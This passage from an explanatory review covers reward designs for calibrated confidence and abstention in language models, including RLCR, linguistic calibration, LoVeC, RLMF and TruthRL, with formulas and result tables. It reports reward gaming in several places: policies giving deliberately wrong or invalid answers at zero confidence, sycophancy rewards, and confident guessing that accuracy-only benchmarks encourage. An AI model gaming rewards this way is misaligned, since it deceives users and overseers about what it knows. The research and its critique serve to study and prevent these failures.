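| Above average | 3 | 0.9 | 2 × 2 × 0.4 = +1.6 | 4.6 |
| Above average | 3 | 0.1 | 2 × 2 × (−0.4) = −1.6 | 1.4 |
| Below average | −1 | 0.9 | 2 × (−2) × 0.4 = −1.6 | −2.6 |
| Below average | −1 | 0.1 | 2 × (−2) × (−0.4) = +1.6 | 0.6 |

With w = 2 the formula simplifies to r̄ + 2s(r − r̄), so stated confidence works like the size of a bet on the answer's score. The policy receives the average score at s = 0 regardless of its answer, while s = 1 doubles the score's distance from the average, whether the score is above or below it.

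The formula has two weaknesses. First, the reward is linear in s, so a policy does best to state 10 when it expects its answer to score even slightly above average, and 0 when it expects a score slightly below. It has no incentive to state 7 when it is right 70% of the time. PPO-M has a similar gap, since confidence levels of 4, 5 and 6 never appear in its training data. Second, the running average mixes scores from different prompts, which have no common zero, so an answer can score above the average because its prompt tends to attract high scores.

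### What the experiments found

Leng and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 20,000 prompts and tested them on six sets of questions. Their main measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

The paper highlights a result from Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the model writing out its reasoning. Compared with using the same prompts and the uncorrected reward model, PPO-M lowered the calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The table also includes results for answers given without written reasoning. Its fourth column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every level it used.

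| GSM8K, Llama3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, uncorrected | 74.3% | 25.5 | 99.8% |
| With reasoning, PPO-M | 77.0% | 19.1 | 96.1% |
| With reasoning, PPO-C | 76.4% | 15.5 | 91.8% |
| Without reasoning, uncorrected | 10.5% | 89.5 | 100% |
| Without reasoning, PPO-M | 11.9% | 83.9 | 95.8% |
| Without reasoning, PPO-C | 10.5% | 80.3 | 90.7% |

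On this reading, average confidence under PPO-M fell by less than four points, and the rest of the 6.44 points came from the gain in accuracy. On a test of 1,319 problems, an accuracy gain of 2.73 points could be due to chance. In the bottom half of the table, where the model answered without showing its working, it got about one problem in nine right, yet its stated confidence was still above 90%. Both methods lowered its confidence by roughly the same amount with and without working, though its accuracy was about seven times as high with working.

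The stated confidence also became only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning, the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama3-8B had a lower calibration error with PPO-M than with ordinary PPO (15.6 points versus 17.7), but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well (0.58 versus 0.63). Most of the improvement seems to come from lowering confidence in general, which helps a model that is overconfident everywhere but does little to help readers decide which answer to check.

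PPO-M and PPO-C had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, ordinary PPO reached 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. PPO-C's score fell as w rose. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 lowered it from 8.03 to 7.87, but also cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 15.5 to 4.6 points when the model answered without reasoning. Combining the two methods gave no further benefit.

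The strongest results came from CDPO, a version for DPO that adds the two confidence terms of PPO-M to the usual DPO loss. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, with reasoning, CDPO cut the calibration error from 41.8 to 18.9 points, while ordinary DPO on the same extra data cut it only to 34.6. The confidence scores did become more informative here, as the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.53 to 0.72. But CDPO posed a greater risk to accuracy. With Llama3-8B, accuracy on an object-counting test fell from 64.8% to 56.7%. Leng and colleagues acknowledge some loss of performance and suggest that the method needs tuning.

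### Confidence tied to preference

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M favors high confidence in answers that judges chose, and PPO-C favors it in answers that scored above average. Suppose a fluent but false account of the canal's opening pleases judges enough to score 1 point above the running average. Under PPO-C, its reward is 2 points above the average if the policy states full confidence, but only 0.2 if the policy states a confidence of 1 out of 10. PPO-C therefore penalizes the policy for expressing doubt about a persuasive false answer. A true but clumsy account that scores below average gets a higher reward if the policy states low confidence in it.

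The instructions to the policy make the target even less clear. The policy must report its confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response, so it could follow the instructions and still report high confidence in a helpful answer with a wrong date.

Leng and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own data. In some mathematics pairs, both answers reached the same result by different steps, and the loss would have trained the reward model to favour low confidence on a correct answer merely because it was the rejected one. They therefore kept only pairs with a large gap in quality ratings, wherever the dataset supplied ratings. This filter removes many near-ties, but it doesn't remove pairs in which judges rated a falsehood much higher than the truth, and may even select for them.

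In the experiments, calibration measured against true answers improved even though training never used any. That could happen only if preference carried some information about truth, or if lowering confidence across the board improved calibration by itself. The GSM8K figures suggest that the second effect accounts for much of the improvement from PPO-M and PPO-C. The gains in separation from CDPO are better evidence for the first.

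The uncorrected reward model scored high confidence above low confidence on nearly every answer, whether judges had chosen or rejected it. PPO-M removes this pressure toward high confidence from the rejected answers, many of which are false, but leaves it on false answers that persuaded the judges. A developer who has no answer key, as with most advice and open-ended writing, may reasonably accept that trade. A developer who has one has less reason to, because they can compare stated confidence with correctness itself when assigning rewards, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does.

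The objection applies only partly to null-space projection. The method finds the hedging direction from pairs of answers with identical content, so it doesn't need a judge to decide which answers deserve confidence. But after the projection, the reward model still ranks answers by what it learned from preferences. If it scores the false year above the true one, removing the hedging direction doesn't correct that error.

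Settling the question would require measuring confidence in the false answers that reward models score highly. A method could lower average calibration error even if confidence in these answers stayed high or rose, and both groups report averages that don't separate these answers from the rest.

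## Calibration: paying for confidence that matches accuracy

A developer with an answer key can reward a policy for stating confidence that matches the truth rather than the judges' preferences. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 70% of the answers the policy gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

### What calibration measures and what it misses

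The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy that Leng and colleagues reported. With n_b of the N answers in confidence bin b, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The Brier score is the average of (q − c)² over individual answers, where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

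Discrimination, which differs from both, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a policy answers 60 easy questions and gets 54 right, then answers 40 hard ones and gets 16 right. Its accuracy is 70% whatever confidence it states, but the three measures vary a good deal with that confidence.

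| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% on easy questions, 80% on hard | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 90% on easy questions, 40% on hard | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

A policy that states its average accuracy every time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't tell a reader which answers to check. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) warn about this case in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. The Brier score distinguishes it from the last row because the score improves with both calibration and discrimination. A policy with accuracy a that always states a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), and any method that scores worse than this would have scored better by repeating one number.

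Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found something close to the uninformative case in *Reinforcement Learning for Better Verbalized Confidence in Long-Form Generation*. They had an untrained Llama-3-8B rate its confidence in each sentence of a fixed set of answers. Its calibration error was 6 points, compared with 21.5 for LUQ, a strong method that samples several answers and measures their agreement. But the rank correlation between its ratings and the sentences' factual accuracy was only 0.09, compared with 0.57 for LUQ.

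Faithfulness is another separate property. An answer is faithful if its wording matches the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If all ten sampled answers state with certainty that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, they are faithful but wrong, because it opened in 1869.

### Deriving a reward for accuracy and calibration

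*Beyond Binary Rewards*, from MIT, introduced a reward called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The policy reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the squared confidence error:

R = c − (q − c)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

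p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows both incentives. Stating a different confidence doesn't change p, so the policy does best by stating q = p, which makes the second term zero. Its average reward is then p², which grows with its chance of being right, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Suppose p is 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
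|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Under a plain correctness reward, the average reward would be 0.7 in all five rows, so training would not favor any confidence level over another. PPO-C's reward is linear in confidence, so it would push the policy's stated confidence to one end of the scale.

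A scoring rule is called proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Squared error is proper, but a policy trained on it alone can get the maximum score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. If the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the expected value of −(q − c)² is −p(1 − p), where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reaches its maximum of zero when p is either 0 or 1. When the MIT team trained a policy on this term alone, it learned to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, ending with perfect calibration and no correct answers. Adding the correctness term removes this incentive, because a deliberate error then scores 0 while an honest attempt has an expected score of p².

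This fix doesn't work for every proper rule. The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalties have no lower limit. With the same correctness bonus of 1, an honest policy's average reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which stays below zero until p reaches about 0.65. On harder questions, the policy earns a higher reward, zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The researchers tested this with a game in which a policy saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic score, the policy learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time. With the squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. The danger may be smaller on ordinary questions. A policy trained with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining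 facts from different passages, kept an accuracy of 59.5%.

When a policy's confidence is calibrated, its expected RLCR reward is the square of its chance of being right. Raising that chance from 80% to 90% therefore adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases. As a side effect, RLCR rewards a policy less for improving on the questions it usually gets wrong.

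### RLCR in and out of its training domain

The main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. To vary the uncertainty, the researchers left both of the necessary paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one from another third, and both from the rest. They then tested the trained model on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six sets of questions from other domains, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

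| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA AUROC | Other domains, accuracy | Other domains, ECE | Other domains, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
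| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier score in the second row is almost exactly what a policy would get by claiming 100% confidence every time, since 1 − 0.63 is 0.37. RLCR's score of 0.21 is a large improvement, but a policy with the same accuracy could get 0.235 by stating 62% confidence for every answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall. The rest came from better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, with a substantial rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. RLCR's accuracy was about one point lower on HotpotQA and no lower elsewhere.

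The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained policy to analyse its own uncertainty cut its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR policy to skip the analysis, its error was still just 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

RLCR was less well calibrated outside the training domain, where its calibration error of 0.21 means that stated confidence missed accuracy by 21 points on average. When the policy gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences often added up to more than 100%. Results also varied by model. On HotpotQA, RLCR's calibration error was 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.38 for the correctness reward, but 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.36. A single test set can also make a badly calibrated method look good. Every method was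 right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so the correctness-trained policy looked well calibrated there because it claimed 85% to 100% confidence on everything.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR matched the correctness reward's accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%) and lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was slightly better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, partly because it had learned to put numbers in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this for questions unrelated to mathematics raised its accuracy on those subjects to 49.8%.

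*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that the squared-error reward generalizes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge its uncertainty about answers it had already written. They used the squared error alone, because the answers were fixed and a correctness term would have made no difference. After training on trivia and general-knowledge questions, the model had a calibration error of 33.3% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, slightly worse than the 32.2% it had before this training.

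Their alternative gives the policy a smoother target than right or wrong. For each training question, they sampled several answers, measured how widely the meanings varied, and converted that spread into a probability of error using a two-parameter curve fitted to questions with known answers. The policy's reward rose as its stated uncertainty approached this probability. Its calibration error was 7.2% on the trivia questions, against 15.7% for the squared error, and 3.15% on GSM8K. Discrimination on GSM8K was nearly identical for the two rewards (AUROC of about 0.67), so the policies ranked their answers about equally well but differed in the uncertainty they stated. These results come from one model and one unseen dataset, whereas RLCR's own tests averaged over six.

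### Long answers and their readers

One number isn't enough to rate a biography with a correct birthplace and a wrong birth date. Band and colleagues instead score what a reader could learn from the text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its answers let readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

During training, the policy writes a paragraph on some topic. A reader sees the paragraph and a question about the topic, and divides 100% of probability among the possible answers. The policy's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer:

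R = log f(x, z)_y,

where z is the paragraph, x the question, y the true answer and f the reader's forecast. If a paragraph leads the reader to put 70% on 1869 and 30% on 1859, the reward is ln 0.7, or −0.36. A flat "1869" would earn 0, the maximum. A flat "1859" would leave no probability on the truth, and its reward would have no lower limit.

The logarithm is safer here than in the guessing game because the forecast covers all the possible answers, so any probability the reader puts on a false answer leaves less for the true one. In the guessing game, the policy had to forecast whether its own answer was right, and it could make that forecast easy by choosing a bad answer.

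Band and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B. They sampled several paragraphs per topic, had a stronger model merge them into one whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs. They then trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Human readers would have been too slow for this step, so two small models replaced them. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other assigned their probabilities. The final test used human readers, who were told to ignore anything they already knew.

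| Llama 2 7B, human readers, TriviaQA | Accuracy of readers' top answer | ECE of readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitation of merged paragraphs | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Imitation, then the forecast reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The model in the first row is a weak baseline for calibration because its training did not encourage it to express doubt. Imitation produced most of the improvement, and the forecast reward added a smaller gain.

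One published example shows how calibration can help readers even when the model's top answer is wrong. The question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns; the correct answer is the silencer. The model trained for factual accuracy credited him with the Maxim machine gun, without hedging. The linguistically calibrated model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%, so its readers would at least see the correct answer as a possibility.

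Calibration was worse on less familiar material, but still better than the accuracy-trained model's. With simulated readers, calibration error was 0.108 on trivia questions, against 0.367 for the accuracy-trained model, and 0.342 against 0.620 on biomedical questions. On biographies, a task absent from training, the share of correct claims rose from 39.9% to 46.8% and calibration error fell from 0.601 to 0.266. Band and colleagues attribute an accuracy gain on this task to the calibrated models' larger share of less precise claims. A policy can be right more often by making less precise claims, and a reward based on one question per paragraph would not always penalize this.

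### Scores for each sentence or claim

Zhang and colleagues put the confidence outside the prose. Their method, LoVeC, trains a policy to follow each sentence with a whole number from 0 to 10. A fact checker with access to evidence gives the sentence its own score, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With c for stated confidence and f for the checker's score, the main part of the reward is a rescaled average of

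f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily but gives no penalty for a false sentence with low confidence. In their tests, it worked better than linear or squared versions. The full reward also includes a term for informativeness, which should discourage deliberate low-confidence errors, and the average factual score of the answers barely changed (0.72 before training and 0.73 after).

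Training used entries from WildHallucinations, a collection of about 7,900 people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about. The table compares LUQ with Llama-3-8B after GRPO training. Only the first dataset resembles the training data.

| Dataset | Brier score, LUQ | Brier score, LoVeC | Rank correlation, LUQ | Rank correlation, LoVeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.568 | 0.631 |
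| Biographies | 0.200 | 0.101 | 0.638 | 0.687 |
| PopQA (varied topics) | 0.167 | 0.101 | 0.625 | 0.630 |

The Brier scores fell by roughly 40% to 60%, but the ranking of sentences from least to most reliable improved only a little, and hardly at all on PopQA. LUQ's agreement scores were not fitted to match accuracy, so simply rescaling them might have closed part of the gap in Brier scores. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed. It ran about 20 times faster than LUQ because it adds only a few tokens to an answer the policy is already writing.

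A sentence may still mix true and false claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the policy reasons about its own knowledge, breaks its answer into single checkable claims and attaches a confidence to each. When Liu and Wang extended RLCR in the obvious way, by adding up correctness and squared error over all the claims, about 95% of the stated confidences ended above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

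The squared error still favours honest confidence, but the incentive was too weak. As training went on, most claims became correct, and overstating confidence in them lowered the reward only slightly. If a claim has an 84% chance of being right, stating 95% instead of 84% lowers the expected reward by 0.11², or about 0.012, whereas replacing a false claim with a true one gains around a hundred times as much. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in content far outweigh differences in calibration.

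Liu and Wang therefore trained the two abilities separately. They first built pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidences, correcting the confidences in one answer of each pair to match a fact checker's verdicts. They used DPO to teach the policy to prefer the corrected answer. They then used GRPO to reward correct claims, leaving the confidence tokens out of the update.

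| FactBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| One joint reward | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Calibration first, then accuracy | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Separate training improved discrimination, which Liu and Wang consider the most useful measure, but the stated confidences remained poorly calibrated. With 84.4% of claims correct, a policy that assigned 84% confidence to every claim would have a Brier score of about 0.13 (lower is better), while the best version scored 0.195. A reader could use that version's confidences to decide which claims to check first, but a stated 60% doesn't reliably mean a 60% chance of being correct.

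### Training words to match internal confidence

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google, 2026) describes the remaining method, RLMF, which aims first at faithfulness. The policy attaches a confidence to each sentence, and the researchers estimate its internal confidence from how consistently it makes the same claims across samples. A sentence counts as faithful if the two confidences are close. The reward combines faithfulness with correctness, ordinary calibration and correct formatting.

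What is new is a second judgement. After answering, the policy also predicts what share of its sentences are faithful. If F is the true share and F′ the prediction, then

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

measures how well it knows its own performance. GRPO reinforces each answer in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average. For answers of above-average faithfulness, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose 80% of an answer's sentences are faithful. A prediction of 90% gives a multiplier of 1.99, and a prediction of 20% gives 1.64. Answers of below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so a policy can't make up for unfaithful sentences by predicting them accurately.

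Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and they use the Brier score to compare internal confidence with accuracy.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, Brier | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Same reward, no multiplier | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
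| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Qwen's training failed without the multiplier and succeeded with it, which produced the paper's headline gain of 63% over standard reinforcement learning. For Llama, the multiplier made a modest difference to faithfulness, and the Brier score was worse with it. Both trained models scored higher on faithfulness than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), although those larger models had only a special prompt to help them and were far more accurate.

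Training was also sensitive to the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues had each model rate how well its wording matched its confidence on each candidate question, then kept the 1,000 questions rated highest and the 1,000 rated lowest. Qwen's accuracy was 57% with these questions and 23% with questions picked at random.

A second model then turns the numbers into ordinary hedges suited to the audience. This step barely changed the faithfulness scores, and human raters preferred its hedges to those of an earlier fine-tuning method more than 90% of the time. Developers can also change the hedging style without repeating the reinforcement learning.

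### The need for known answers

Preference data record only which answer was preferred, which is not enough to compute any of these rewards. RLCR needs an answer key, linguistic calibration needs questions with known answers about each topic, and the methods for sentences and claims need a fact checker. PPO-M and PPO-C need none of these because they use preference as a proxy for correctness.

It is unclear how a reward that favours agreement over truth affects calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 exam questions, calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the title. Sahoo suggests that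 training was too short and that the model was resistant to it, since it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training. The experiment measured the probabilities that the model gave to the options A to D, so it couldn't have detected a change in the confidence the model expresses in words.

Sahoo then applied a standard correction to the probabilities, fitted on 200 questions with known answers. It lowered the calibration error of the agreement-trained model from 0.107 to 0.042 and that of the original model, which had no fine-tuning, from 0.101 to 0.060. Sahoo interprets the 0.042 as a lasting effect of the bad reward because a model with neutral fine-tuning reached 0.037. But that interpretation is hard to defend, because the agreement-trained model ended up better calibrated than the original.

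Even where a checker exists, the policy learns to predict its verdicts, including its errors. If a checker wrongly judges one claim in ten at random, a policy that is right 90% of the time gets the highest expected reward by stating 82% confidence, because the checker will accept 82% of its claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Systematic errors are worse, because a checker that accepts a popular myth rewards high confidence in that myth. Answer keys can distort confidence in a similar way. The HotpotQA experiments counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly, so a correct answer worded differently would have trained the policy to report lower confidence.

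Developers can reduce the number of labels they need. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the checker for their DPO training data with a frozen copy of the model being trained. The results were slightly worse, but still better than LUQ's. Jenane and colleagues needed known answers only to fit their two-parameter curve, and took the rest of the signal from how well the model's sampled answers agreed. That signal is weakest on errors the model makes consistently. If the model gives the false date 1859 in every sample, the curve assigns it the same low chance of error as a correct answer given in every sample.

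## Abstention: what saying "I don't know" should earn

A policy abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the answer. For example, it might respond "I don't know" when asked what year the Suez Canal opened. A hedged response still gives a date. In a safety refusal, the policy declines because an answer could do harm, though it may have the answer. A policy can also evade the question, for instance by replying that the canal transformed world trade, which neither gives a date nor warns the reader that the policy lacks one.

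A grader that counts every reply without an answer as an abstention rewards evasions and needless safety refusals as much as honest admissions of ignorance.

An abstention should earn more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. A reward model trained on people's ratings may score abstentions below wrong answers, because participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were even less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Developers can avoid this by setting the reward for an abstention themselves and checking answers against a key.

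### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. (In the calibration formulas, c marked whether an answer was right. Here it is the penalty.) A policy that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)c on average by answering. This is more than the 0 it would get for abstaining when

p > c / (1 + c).

| Penalty c | Answer only if p exceeds | Average reward for answering when p = 0.7 |
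|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A penalty of 9 for each wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice even for a policy that is right 70% of the time.

The same calculation works for other reward values. If a right answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, the threshold is (A − W) / (R − W). When A is halfway between W and R, the threshold is 50%.

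A policy can follow the threshold only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. The earlier policy gets 54 of 60 easy questions right and 16 of 40 hard ones. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and answering everything earns 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 points. If the policy can't tell easy questions from hard ones, it does best by never answering, which earns 0 points. If it can, it answers only the easy ones and earns 54 − 3 × 6 = 36.

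### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. They revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Pretraining leaves every model with gaps in its knowledge. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so it can't work out a birthday it never read. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the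 model's probabilities roughly match the text it learned from. Later training can break that match, so the result explains how false statements arise but doesn't show that they are inevitable in a finished model.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how benchmarks grade answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention earns 0, while a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average, so abstaining is never the best response. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Developers use benchmark scores to choose among models, data and algorithms, so they end up favouring those that lead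 to more guessing.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns show scores per 100 questions under the scoring rule above.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Deducting one point for each wrong answer reverses the order. GPT-5-mini still scores below zero, because it was right on only 43% of the questions it answered, and under this penalty a model must be right on more than 50% to score above zero.

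Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to existing benchmarks and stating them in each question, which they call an open rubric. The model is instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, which matches the 2026 version of the paper, but the 2025 version gives 2. When the question stated that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini lost nothing by being able to abstain.

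They also tested whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without and with the safeguard, from tests in February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | c = 1, penalty not stated | c = 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
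| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers accuracy in every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The middle column shows that penalizing wrong answers is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps separately, as it raised all four models' scores without the safeguard. But the models were still poor at identifying which questions they could answer correctly. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

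The weakest step in the argument is the claim that leaderboards shape how models behave. The proof that guessing wins under accuracy grading is simple and sound, but how far developers give in to that incentive is an empirical question, and developers facing the same leaderboards have released very different models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the related objection that changing a benchmark's scoring alters training rewards only where developers also train on the benchmark, and it argues that reformed benchmarks don't replace training for honesty.

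Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge what an ordinary user wants. Their three categories also don't account for hedges, partial answers or requests for clarification.

### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the scoring rule as a training reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. They train with GRPO and compute each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

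An ordinary right-or-wrong reward can't train a policy to abstain. Suppose, in a group of two answers, the policy abstains once and gives a wrong answer once.

| Answer | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under the two-valued reward, the wrong answer and the abstention both score the average, so training changes nothing. Using 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1 would make no difference, because the two would still tie. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstention falls below the average and training discourages it. Training therefore discourages abstentions in some groups and never encourages them, which explains why they almost disappeared when Wei and colleagues trained with this reward.

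The three-valued reward can encourage or discourage abstention. In a group of any size, an abstention scores above the group's average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the 50% threshold also applies within the group.

Wei and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions from the CRAG question-answering benchmark, then tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table gives averages across the four for Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents. The last column is the share of responses that were neither right nor wrong.

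| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

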